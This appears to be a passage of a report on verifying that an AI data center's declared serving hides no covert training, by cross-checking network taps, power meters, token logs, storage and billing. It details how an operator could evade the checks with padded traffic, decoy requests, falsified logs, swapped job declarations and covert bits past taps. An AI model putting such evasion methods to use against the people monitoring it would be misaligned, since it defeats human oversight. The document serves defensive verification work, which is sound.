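# Cross-checking an AI cluster's network traffic against electricity, token counts, storage and billing

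## Checking a claim that an AI cluster is serving users

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips in one data center, connected by a fast internal network. Companies use clusters mainly for training and serving. Training produces a model by processing huge amounts of text and gradually adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Serving, also called inference, runs a finished model to answer people's requests without changing its parameters. The same chips can do either job, and an operator can use software to switch them from one to the other.

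Some proposed AI agreements would restrict large training runs but not serving. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that enforcing such a rule requires someone who can tell the two apart on monitored hardware. An operator who wants to train in secret has an obvious cover story, which is that the whole cluster is serving customers. An outside inspector can test this claim by checking whether network traffic, electricity use, usage logs, storage activity and customer payments are consistent with one another.

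### An imaginary cluster

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 chips and declares that all of them serve customers. In fact, 70,000 serve customers (the declared work) and the other 30,000 train a new model (the hidden work). The inspector has put a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints passing data, on every line between the data center and the outside world. The data crossing those lines is called boundary traffic.

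Serving produces a lot of boundary traffic, mostly because of how chat services send their answers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often a few characters long, and a streaming service typically sends each token as soon as the model produces it, in its own small package of data. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) put the packaging at about 200 bytes per token, far more than the text inside it. For a worst-case estimate, they also assume that one chip produces 2,000 tokens a second. At those rates, the imaginary cluster would send out about 40 gigabytes a second if every chip served at full speed. The 70,000 chips that do serve would send 28 gigabytes a second and training adds almost nothing, so an inspector who knew what to expect would notice that about 12 gigabytes a second were missing.

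The operator can fill the gap with padding, traffic that exists only to make the cluster look as if it is serving users. Padding takes very little hardware. Twelve gigabytes a second is 96 gigabits, which fits on one 100-gigabit link, a size that Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical at the edge of a data center. They also cite a Google system in which one ordinary server handles 37 gigabits a second with negligible load on its processor. At that rate, three such servers could carry enough padding to imitate the traffic of 30,000 AI chips, without running a model. The traffic is encrypted, so an inspector who only counts bytes can't tell answers from noise.

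Counting bytes is a crude check. An inspector could also examine the sizes and timing of packets, which remain visible when traffic is encrypted. The classifiers in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) learn from labelled examples to guess from these patterns which model is answering, or what category of prompt it received. To pass a check like this, padding would have to imitate the timing of real answers as well as their volume. This probably makes faking user traffic only a little harder, since the classifiers choose from a fixed list of known candidates and weren't tested against an operator who shapes packets to fool them.

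Padding the traffic is harder when an inspector can ask what the bytes were. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the tap fingerprints everything that enters or leaves the cluster, the operator has to keep the readable originals, and the inspector can later demand the original behind any fingerprint. A separate facility then runs the request again to see whether it produces the recorded output. Random filler would fail this test, so the operator would have to use decoy requests, which are invented prompts that a model really processes, and every decoy would take chip time away from the hidden training.

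### What one request leaves behind

When a customer types a question, the encrypted request passes the tap and the data center's router, a gateway inside decrypts it, and the internal network carries it to a server. The chips first read the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of heavy computing that draws more power than the steps that follow. The model then writes the answer, say 500 tokens, one token at a time, and the tokens travel back out along the same path. The server works on many customers' answers together and adds or drops requests at every step, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models the power draw of serving as a broad spread of fluctuations with no regular rhythm.

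The tap at the boundary records a small prompt coming in and roughly 100 kilobytes going out. The operator's token log, which records how many tokens each request used, gains an entry. The electricity meter registers the energy, but nobody could pick out a single request from its readings. At 2,000 tokens a second, the answer occupies one chip for a quarter of a second. That uses less than 300 joules if the chip draws about 1,100 watts, the peak in Kimpson and colleagues' model.

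A request is less certain to appear in storage records. The model's parameters are already in the chips' memory, so the cluster can answer without using a disk. The service may save the conversation or fetch a file the customer uploaded earlier, or it may do neither. Billing records are also less certain to reflect a request. A request adds to the bill of a business that pays by the token, but a subscriber pays the same whatever they ask, and someone on a free plan pays nothing. An inspector therefore can't expect every genuine request to appear in every record, and shouldn't trust all the records equally, since the operator writes some of them itself.

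### What one training step leaves behind

The other 30,000 chips work in steps of about a second each. In each step, every chip runs a share of the training text through the model (the forward pass), then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the errors (the backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari. It produces a long list of adjustments, called gradients, which the chips have to pool so that the whole model changes consistently. The chips compute little during this exchange, so the power draw falls. Then they update the parameters and start the next step. No chip can run ahead, because they all have to wait for the slowest one at each step.

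Hardly any of this reaches the boundary. The training text can arrive long before the run starts, and the finished model may never leave. If it does, a one-terabyte model (the size Cankaya and colleagues use as an example) amounts to 25 seconds of the traffic that the imaginary operator already claims to send. Inside the cluster, however, the gradients create heavy traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use this difference to propose giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another and a link to everything else with enough bandwidth for tokens but not for gradients.

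The training step creates no entry in the token log, and no customer pays for it. It may read new training text from storage. The operator will also want to save a copy of the partly trained model (a checkpoint) occasionally, so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the run.

A training step can't avoid using electricity. On the same figures as before, one second of work on 30,000 chips takes up to 33 million joules, as much as 120,000 of those 500-token answers, but no such answers appear at the boundary or in the log. Power use also rises and falls with each step, and Kimpson and colleagues model large training runs at between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second. In the recordings behind *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a single update could remain visible with serving before and after it, at least in the configurations studied. But a meter records only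 the power cycle, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar cycle also triggers their detector.

### Did the serving happen, and did anything else?

An inspector has to keep two questions apart. Did the declared serving happen? And did anything else happen as well? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in much the same place. One of their goals is to verify declared uses of computing, including that a model's outputs came about as the operator claims. Another is to verify that there are no undeclared uses, which for a known data center means accounting for everything it did. (They add the search for secret data centers, which no comparison of one cluster's records can help with.)

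Replaying log entries can show that the logged work took place, but not that the log is complete. Suppose the inspector has 3,200 randomly chosen entries from the imaginary cluster's log replayed, and every output matches. By the arithmetic of Cankaya and colleagues, if just one entry in a thousand were false, a sample of that size would include a false one with about 96% probability. So the serving in the log almost certainly took place. But all 3,200 entries describe work on the 70,000 serving chips, because the log omits the training. The inspector could replay the entire log without learning anything about the other 30,000 chips.

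The log would show only 70% of what the cluster could produce at full speed, but the operator could explain that demand drops at night, some machines are waiting for repair, and the company keeps capacity in reserve. Honest clusters have idle chips too. This version of the deception requires only a true log and a believable account of the spare capacity, so the operator doesn't need padding or a forged log. The operator needs padding and invented entries when claiming that the cluster is full, and a replay has a fair chance of catching those.

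To find out whether anything else ran, the inspector needs to know either how much work the cluster could have done or how much energy it used. Subtracting the part that the declared work accounts for leaves the residual. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure of this kind, which they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspector checks the register, partly by rerunning some of the work. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation, which Scher and Thiergart call non-trivial for most methods of classifying what chips do.

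A power meter measures total electricity use but can't confirm that the declared work really ran, which is the opposite weakness from the log's. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, therefore have to assume that it ran when they calculate how much hidden computing a power reading fails to exclude. Replay can support that assumption, but it doesn't check the remaining computing. The boundary tap isn't enough by itself either. Cankaya and colleagues state that their tap is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving and does not directly prevent the work. For the computing itself, they point to other methods, including throughput accounting.

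### Whether any rule in force requires such checks

As of early December 2026, no agreement seems to require a check on what an AI cluster computes. The agreements that made the news in the autumn deal with other things. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, but the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) include no such check.

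The United States and China have gone no further. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI.) VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two leaders agreed at their November meeting that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but that no written statement from the talks includes this. It also reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which suggests that international inspectors are unlikely soon.

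The nearest thing to a binding duty is a US export rule that took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data center will give a company based in China or another listed country more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the 30,000 hidden chips were H100s, they would provide about 40 times that amount.

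Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) lists using remote access to train models for such companies among the activities that need a licence under the rule. So whether US law requires a licence can now depend on what a cluster trains and for whom. The evidence the rule requires is paperwork. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers' ownership, and US-headquartered recipients in five countries must report monthly. None of these accounts of the rule mentions measuring traffic or power.

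Malaysia may come closer. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, but this is still a plan, and the only source for it is The Vanguard USA. Cankaya and colleagues describe the binding AI laws they cite, from the EU and China among others, as rules on acceptable uses, transparency and testing. A US order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but it relied on the developers' own reports, and the government rescinded it in January 2025.

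The checks are still proposals and experiments. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research and development, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. The results from 2026 are encouraging but have major limitations. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which reads counters built into the chips, recognises training with 98.2% accuracy overall and 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads, provided the operator can't tamper with the counters. Kimpson and colleagues have tested their power-rhythm detector only on simulated data centers, and Cankaya and colleagues say their tap still needs empirical validation. None of the three methods uses storage records or bills.

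## The available records and who controls them

The inspector of the imaginary cluster must first decide which records to ask for. The operator produces many of them in its normal business, and the electricity company, the bank and the customers hold others. The inspector can also install its own instruments, mainly network taps and power meters. The table lists ten records with their typical time resolutions, which differ from site to site.

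| Record | What it measures | Time resolution | Custodian | Ways to falsify it | Confidential information it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary traffic | Data entering and leaving the data center | Microseconds or finer, coarser if the tap reports in batches | Inspector (fingerprints) and operator (readable data) | Padding, decoy requests, a connection without a tap | Traffic volume; prompts and answers if someone opens the originals |
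| Internal network traffic | Data moving between chips, or between chips and storage | As above, but perhaps only samples | As above | Traffic kept on links without taps, false labels | Model parameters, training data |
| Utility meter | Electricity delivered to the site | 15 to 60 minutes | Utility | Collusion, power generated on site, pointless computing | Size and daily pattern of operations |
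| On-site power meters | Electricity used by a building, row or rack | Seconds, or milliseconds with special equipment | Operator, or inspector if it installs them | Recalibrated sensors, circuits without meters, pointless computing | Type and timing of work |
| Chip counters | Power, activity and memory use of each chip | Fractions of a second to seconds | Operator | Altered firmware or software, omitted chips | Efficiency and working methods |
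| Token log | Tokens used by each request | Each request | Operator | Invented, inflated or missing entries | Sales volume, customers' habits |
| Storage log | Files read and written | Each operation, or periodic totals | Operator | Missing or mislabelled entries | Size of models and datasets |
| Invoices | Amounts charged | Usually a month | Operator, with copies held by customers | Invented sales, affiliated buyers | Prices, customers' names |
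| Bank payments | Money received | A day | Bank | Circular payments through affiliates | Revenue, customers' names |
| Customers' usage records | Requests sent and answers received | From each request to a month | Customers | Collusion, customers that exist only on paper | Customers' own business |

The operator keeps five of these records, including most of the detailed ones, unless the inspector brings its own power meters. Outsiders keep coarser records. For example, a half-hourly meter reading can't show a one-second training step, but it can show that the site used more electricity than the declared work needs.

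Proposals for AI verification have focused on the technical records. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. Three use technology: security features in the chips, network taps, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. None of the six is based on invoices, payments or customers' records, though an intelligence agency might collect them.

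### How a network tap works

The longer links in a data center are glass fibers that carry data as rapid changes in the brightness of light. A passive tap diverts part of that light to the inspector's equipment, usually between 10 and 50% according to CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs*. The rest continues to its destination, dimmer but without delay. In the simplest design, the manufacturer fuses two fibers side by side so that some of the light crosses from one into the other. The splitter contains no electronics, so both parties can examine it under a microscope for signs of tampering.

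An active tap receives the data and sends it out again. This adds a delay, and a broken tap cuts the connection. But an active tap can erase hidden messages, which an operator could encode in the exact timing of packets or in spare fields of their headers. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026), Cankaya recommends active taps at the boundary, where the delay is negligible next to the 10 to 100 milliseconds a model typically takes to generate a token. He prefers passive taps for the much busier links between chips.

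With either type, a simple processor behind the tap computes the fingerprints that go to the inspector. The operator can put its own splitter on the tap's outgoing line and recompute every fingerprint to confirm that the inspector's device isn't leaking anything else, so neither side needs to trust the other's processor.

Frankfurt's stock exchange already uses 60 similar devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, according to Cankaya's June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. This shows that the hardware can keep up with fast links. It is weaker evidence that the devices would resist tampering, because the exchange installs them in its own network, while an inspector would have to install them in the operator's.

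### Where the taps go and what they cost

An inspector tapping traffic at the cluster's boundary has to place the tap either outside or inside the gateway that decrypts incoming requests. A tap outside the gateway records encrypted data, so the operator has to keep the keys for an auditing facility to read the data later. Cankaya and colleagues place their tap just inside the gateway, where the traffic is readable, although the inspector still receives only fingerprints. In either position, the tap misses traffic on any cable that reaches the chips without passing through it, so the design also requires physical monitoring of the building.

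Boundary taps are cheap because little data crosses the boundary. In his April note, Cankaya estimates that a data center with 200,000 chips, all serving models, would send out about 600 gigabits a second. He then allows for 100 times as much, in case other traffic is heavier than expected. Tapping that amount would take about 150 programmable chips and 300 transceivers (parts that convert between light and electrical signals), costing $885,000 in total. He puts this at just under 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a data center of the same size that cost about $9.3 billion.

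The building may contain several networks to tap. Cisco (2025) describes AI data centers with a dedicated back-end network, which keeps the traffic between AI chips separate from everything else. The chips also exchange data with storage, sometimes over another network. A tap on the storage links can show which datasets the chips read and when they save a checkpoint. A tap on the links between chips can capture gradients, which serving a model doesn't produce.

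Recording all the traffic between chips would take an impossible amount of storage. Cankaya therefore proposes putting a splitter on every link between groups of 256 chips and having an optical switch pick one link at a time at random. The inspector would capture only about 0.01% of the traffic, but the operator couldn't predict which part. He prices this at about $25,000 for a group of chips worth $12 million, or 0.2%. Taps deeper in the network cost more, partly because the operator may have to replace transceivers. He estimates that optical taps inside the data center would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% of the data center's total cost.

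The note gives two ranges for storage taps, 0.3–0.5% and 0.6–0.75%. Its component prices add up to the lower range, or to roughly the higher one if the operator also has to replace transceivers.

If the imaginary cluster cost as much per chip as Colossus 1, it would be worth about $4.7 billion. Boundary taps would cost less than half a million dollars, and internal ones between $9 million and $70 million. Cankaya calculated the percentages behind these figures from list prices and published designs, not from an installed system. They cover only parts, not the physical security that would stop an operator from running a cable around the tap. He is also lead author of the boundary tap design and sole author of the working paper, so the three documents don't independently confirm one another.

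### What engineers have yet to solve

It isn't clear how much light a tap can take without disrupting the link. Corning's *Optical power strength loss?* (2024) reports tests of the company's own taps on 400-gigabit links, in which every link kept working when the tap took half the light. But the fibers were only half as long as the transceivers allow, and a real data center has extra connectors that also lose light. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers showing that some links in a large fleet already receive much less light than others. He expects even a tap that takes 10% to raise the failure rate measurably, and a brief fault on one link can interrupt a training run. A tap that takes 5% would leave more light for the link but give the inspector a fainter signal.

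Many links can't be tapped by splitting light, because chips in the same rack often communicate over copper cables. Tapping those cables would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects at least a year's work before anyone could manufacture such a tap. More than 9,000 of Google's chips can form a single group, or pod, and traffic from a training run that fits in one pod would never cross a tap placed between pods. The 30,000 hidden chips in the imaginary cluster would need four pods of 9,000, so a run using all of them would probably send traffic through such a tap, but a run using a quarter of them wouldn't.

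Cankaya thinks the most important unknown about boundary taps is how much information an operator could still smuggle past them. His rough guess is about 100 bits a second if strict rules govern what may leave the building. At that rate, smuggling out the one-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about 2,500 years, compared with a month at three megabits a second. The guess needs testing against real traffic, and he had no data on what normally crosses the boundary of an AI data center.

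Some newer chips can also encrypt their traffic with keys that even the operator can't retrieve, which would make the fingerprinted data unreadable later. Cankaya estimates that sampling the traffic between chips under a worldwide agreement would take about 390,000 optical switches, but manufacturers made only around 10,000 in 2023. He suggests starting with boundary taps, adding storage taps within months or a year, and leaving the links between chips until switch production has grown. Baker and colleagues expect that, until such problems are solved, determined operators will be able to get around checks that use taps, sensors or chip features.

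### Three kinds of independence

Two records that agree are good evidence only if a cheater would have had trouble changing both. This depends on three things:

- **Separate custodians:** no single party can alter both records.
- **Separate measuring instruments:** different devices or programs made the measurements, so one faulty or doctored device can't distort both.
- **Separate underlying sources:** the records go back to different events or data, so one false input can't end up in both.

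Two records can have different custodians and instruments but still depend on the same underlying source. For example, the inspector could compare its boundary tap with the internet provider's count of the bytes it carried, but padding would raise both counts equally because both count the same bytes. The tap and a power meter are a better pair, since padding hardly raises electricity use.

An operator that charges by the token may generate its invoices directly from the token log. The invoice and the log then rely on the same measurement, even though the customer holds a copy of the invoice. If the operator adds a million invented requests to the log, the invoice grows to match and the two records still agree. The bank payment provides some further evidence, since a genuine customer would object to paying for requests it never sent, but it adds little if the customer belongs to the operator.

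A customer's own usage records are better still, as long as the customer's software did the counting and the figures don't come from the operator's website. The customer then both measures the usage and keeps the records, independently of the operator. But these records count the same requests as the token log, so if the operator secretly pays a customer to send pointless requests, both records will rise together.

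The power counters on the operator's chips provide a separate record from the token counts and the request log, but their readings pass through the chips' firmware and the operator's software before the inspector sees them. The operator could edit the readings to fit the log. The counters are more useful alongside a power meter that the inspector controls. If the readings from all 100,000 chips add up to much less than the meter shows, even after allowing for cooling and other equipment, then either someone has altered the readings or something else is using the power. Neither instrument would detect chips doing pointless calculations to use up electricity, because those chips do draw the power.

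A utility that belongs to the same state as the cluster is harder to judge. It is probably still a separate custodian if the inspector suspects only the company, but not if the inspector suspects the state. In his working paper, Cankaya plans for an operator that is a government acting together with all the companies in its country. The utility and the domestic banks, internet providers and customers would then count as one custodian. The inspector would need its own meter on the incoming power lines, and usage records from customers abroad would be better evidence than any number from customers at home.

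The inspector's own instruments need the same scrutiny. If every tap contains the same processor from the same factory, one hidden flaw could disable them all. Cankaya therefore suggests building taps from several simple processors from different suppliers and comparing their outputs. The inspector then has separate instruments, but they all measure traffic on the same cable.

### What to secure first

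The inspector should start with the data it can't recover later. Taps and power meters can't record anything from before they were installed, so the inspector should first trace every data cable and power line entering the building, including lines from generators on the site. It should then install the taps and its own power meters and synchronise their clocks. If the clocks differ, a burst of traffic and the electricity used to produce it may appear to have happened at different times.

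The operator's own records are the token log, the storage log, the chip counters and the invoices. The operator can alter these at any time, so the inspector needs a commitment to each of them at short, fixed intervals, such as every hour. A commitment is a file's fingerprint, which the operator hands over while keeping the file itself. If the operator later changes a single entry, the file no longer matches the fingerprint. Each commitment should cover every entry from its interval, so that the operator can't add or remove entries afterwards without being detected. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are difficult to falsify, possibly with the help of cryptography, among the ways to check AI developers.

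The inspector can collect records from the utility, banks and customers a little later, because the operator can't edit those files directly. The inspector should still ask them early to keep their records, since many businesses eventually delete detailed usage data. It should also have the operator commit to the full customer list before contacting anyone on it. Otherwise, the operator could quietly drop customers whose answers turn out to be inconvenient.

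The inspector should announce which entries it will check only after the operator has committed to the log. If 1% of the entries in the token log are false, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%, however long the log is. But if the operator learned the 300 choices before committing, it could run just those requests and invent any of the others, with almost no chance of detection. At a quarter of a second each, the 300 requests would take one chip little more than a minute.

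*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes the same order for boundary traffic. A device controlled by the inspector records commitments as the data passes, and the inspector later challenges randomly selected outputs. The selection must also be unpredictable, because an operator who knew that the inspector always checked Monday mornings could falsify the logs for the rest of the week.

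An operator might worry that the inspector will pick entries in order to learn business secrets. To prevent this, the two parties could select the sample using random numbers that neither controls. Cankaya and colleagues describe a way to produce such numbers, which they use inside their tap to overwrite spare packet fields. Each party commits to a number before either reveals one, and the two numbers together determine the result.

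An operator can still commit to a false log, but with hourly commitments it has to invent the entries within the hour and make them fit the traffic and electricity already recorded, without knowing which entries the inspector will check.

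## Converting traffic, tokens, energy and money into one account

The inspector now has bytes from the network tap, tokens from the log, kilowatt-hours from the meters and dollars from the invoices. The most convenient common unit for comparing them is the chip-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. Baker and colleagues note that the industry already bills customers in chip-hours. They also consider chips easier to account for than data or algorithms, because chips are specialised and take up a lot of space.

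Compute accounting checks that the declared work explains nearly all the computing. Once everything is converted to chip-hours, this check is a subtraction. If all 100,000 chips in the imaginary cluster were busy all day, they worked 2.4 million chip-hours. The true token log explains 1.68 million of these, and the remaining 720,000 are the day's hidden training.

Converting the measurements to a common unit is harder than subtracting one from another. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. One operator can therefore need many times as many chip-hours as another to process a thousand tokens.

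### Three ways to balance the account

Baker and colleagues describe three methods, each with its own way of handling this uncertainty.

| Method | Total computing | Computing that the declared work explains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × highest plausible utilisation) | An honest but inefficient operator can't explain all its chip-hours |
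| Estimate operations from power | Operations, inferred from electricity use | Declared operations × lowest plausible ratio of executed to necessary operations | Operations per joule depend on the work |
| Match physical patterns | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose power use or traffic fits the pattern of verified work | The operator might fit the same pattern into fewer chip-hours |

An inspector who assumes efficient work has to choose a utilisation. Suppose the operator achieves 30%. If the inspector assumes 40%, a quarter of the operator's honest chip-hours will look unexplained. If the inspector assumes 20%, the operator can finish the declared work in two-thirds of the allowed time and train in the remaining third. Baker and colleagues prefer to err on the high side, which prevents cheating but causes false alarms. They suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency,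 possibly with compensation.

Estimating operations from power avoids that choice but requires another, which is how many operations to assume per joule. That figure depends on the number format the chip uses, how often it fetches data from memory, its clock speed and its temperature. A power reading may therefore give only a set of possible operation counts, such as one for training and a different one for serving.

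Baker and colleagues show how an operator could exploit the menu. Suppose one server can do either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares that the first server did A and the second did B, but actually runs B on the first and A on the second. It can then show the 100 operations of each job that it declared and keep another 100 of each for itself. To prevent this, the inspector would have to reject any declared arrangement if swapping the jobs would have got more done.

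Recomputation is a further problem when checking training. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so chips often discard some and calculate them again. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. If the inspector accepts that ratio as normal, an operator that stores its results could hide 5 × 10^24 operations of other work. But if the inspector allows for no recomputation, an honest operator that recomputes can't explain a third of what its chips did. The rules could limit recomputation, but Baker and colleagues expect a complete ban to make training substantially less efficient. They consider this method easier to apply to serving, because serving normally involves no recomputation.

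An inspector can match physical patterns without counting operations, but needs to know what patterns the declared work produces. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the inspector temporary access to the code while instruments record power and network activity. After that, the inspector reviews the code again only if readings stray from this baseline. They think that if the inspector never had this access, an operator could disguise training as serving with a tolerable slowdown, for example 20%.

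The inspector can combine some of these methods. If an operator secretly found a faster way to serve its model, it would have more spare chip-hours than the inspector would calculate from the assumed efficiency, but the change might also produce an unfamiliar power pattern.

### DeepSeek's day of serving

Operators rarely publish enough data for an outsider to attempt these conversions, but the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released figures for 24 hours of serving its V3 and R1 models, starting at noon Beijing time on 27 February 2025. The models ran on servers, or nodes, with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. Hardware and software have changed a great deal since then, but the example still shows how the arithmetic works.

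The service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the company's report. Of the input tokens, 342 billion were cached, meaning they belonged to text the system had already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. The system can load stored results for these tokens from disk instead of computing them again.

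Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives a daily cost of $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, which is 43,536 chip-hours, or an average of exactly 226.75 nodes. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) gives the average throughput of a node as 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens a second. Dividing the day's average tokens per second by these rates gives the number of nodes the work should have needed.

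| Work | Tokens | Tokens per second per node | Node-hours | Average number of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading input | 608 billion | 73,700 | 2,292 | 95.5 |
| Writing output | 168 billion | 14,800 | 3,153 | 131.4 |
| Total | | | 5,445 | 226.9 |

The result matches the 226.75 nodes to within 0.1%, but this proves very little because DeepSeek probably calculated the rates from the same logs. If a rate was calculated by dividing tokens by node-hours, dividing the tokens by that rate returns the original node-hours. The match is closer than the rounding of the published rates would lead one to expect, because rounding the output rate to the nearest hundred could shift the result by 0.4 nodes, several times the actual difference.

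If serving had needed only 200 nodes and the other 26.75 had secretly trained a model all day, DeepSeek would have divided its tokens by the time of all 226.75 nodes and published rates about 12% too low. The calculation in the table would have given the same answer. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek did this, but the published figures couldn't reveal it.

DeepSeek openly moves nodes from serving to research and training at night, when demand falls. An inspector would therefore need to know when each node switched, because a daily average could hide a few hours of extra training.

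### Rates from outside the operator's logs

The inspector needs rates measured or calculated without the operator's records. Developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, published some in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). They report running the model on 12 nodes, each with eight H100 chips, which are close relatives of the H800. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, they reached 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per node.

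At those rates, DeepSeek's day of serving would have needed about 222 nodes if the chips had processed the 342 billion cached tokens afresh, or about 146 if those tokens had required no work. The first figure again looks like a good match, but the true number is probably between the two. Loading a cached token takes much less work than processing a new one, which favours the lower figure. But DeepSeek's service wrote each token with an average of 4,989 tokens of context, more than the 2,000-token prompts in the LMSYS test, and longer contexts slow the chips down.

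So rates from outside DeepSeek leave between 5 and 81 nodes unexplained, or 2% to 36% of the total. This match is much weaker than the one in the table, but it's more informative because a false log wouldn't automatically produce it.

Another approach is to calculate the rates from the hardware. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains why this is difficult for a model like DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters, divided into groups called experts, and uses only 37 billion for each token. But the server handles many requests together, and each may need different experts, so the chips may have to load nearly the whole model from memory. Memory speed can then limit throughput, and the operator needs a great many simultaneous users to run the model efficiently.

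A rough calculation shows how assuming efficient work could mislead an inspector. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 7.4 × 10^10 in total, so the day's 434 billion output and uncached input tokens needed about 3.2 × 10^22 operations. Baker and colleagues use a peak of 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second for an H100. At that speed, the 1,814 chips in DeepSeek's average pool could have done 3.1 × 10^23 operations in a day, so their useful utilisation was only about 10%. An inspector who assumed a modest 20% would have concluded that almost half the chips were doing something else.

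The peak speed used to calculate utilisation is also debatable. DeepSeek lists 1.35 × 10^15 operations a second as the best speed of its own arithmetic code on chips of this generation. Using that figure as the peak raises utilisation to about 15%.

### How quickly the rates change

Newer chips generate tokens faster. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 output tokens per second per chip on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, 2.7 times the H100 figure. At that rate, about 256 chips could have generated DeepSeek's 168 billion output tokens in a day, a job that took the equivalent of 1,051 H800s at DeepSeek's own rates.

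The operator's choices affect token output as much as the hardware does. A server that handles more users at once produces more tokens in total but answers each user more slowly. In *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs B300*, a summer 2026 comparison by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, the same B200 chip running the same model processes 842 tokens a second at a moderate speed per user but only 93 when each user gets very fast answers. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI325X* compares different chips at the same speed per user and finds an elevenfold gap.

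The table converts these rates into energy, assuming that each chip draws the 1,100 watts used earlier for the imaginary cluster. Real power draw varies between chips, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Chip | Source and conditions | Tokens per second per chip | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | DeepSeek's published average, February 2025 | 1,850 | 0.6 |
| H100 | LMSYS, May 2025 | 2,790 | 0.4 |
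| GB200 NVL72 | LMSYS, June 2025 | 7,583 | 0.15 |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis, 78 tokens per second per user | 842 | 1.3 |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis, 143 tokens per second per user | 251 | 4.4 |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis, 207 tokens per second per user | 93 | 12 |
| GB200 NVL72 | SemiAnalysis, 37 tokens per second per user | 7,073 | 0.16 |
| MI325X | SemiAnalysis, 37 tokens per second per user | 636 | 1.7 |

The tests used prompts of different lengths, so only rows from the same test are directly comparable. Many services use separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* warns that for these services it divides throughput by the chips doing one of the two jobs, not by all of them. An inspector who treated the output rate as an average over all chips would have missed the nodes that read the input, which were about 42% of the total on the day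 DeepSeek reported.

Rates can also go out of date within weeks. When DeepSeek released its V4 model, the software for running it on AMD's chips worked badly, and SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster by day 26. Most of that gain came from fixing software that started out poor, so it isn't typical. But an inspector still using the launch-day rate would have accepted 100 times as many chip-hours as the work needed. The inspector should measure the rates again whenever the operator changes its model, chips or serving software.

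### From tokens to bytes, energy and money

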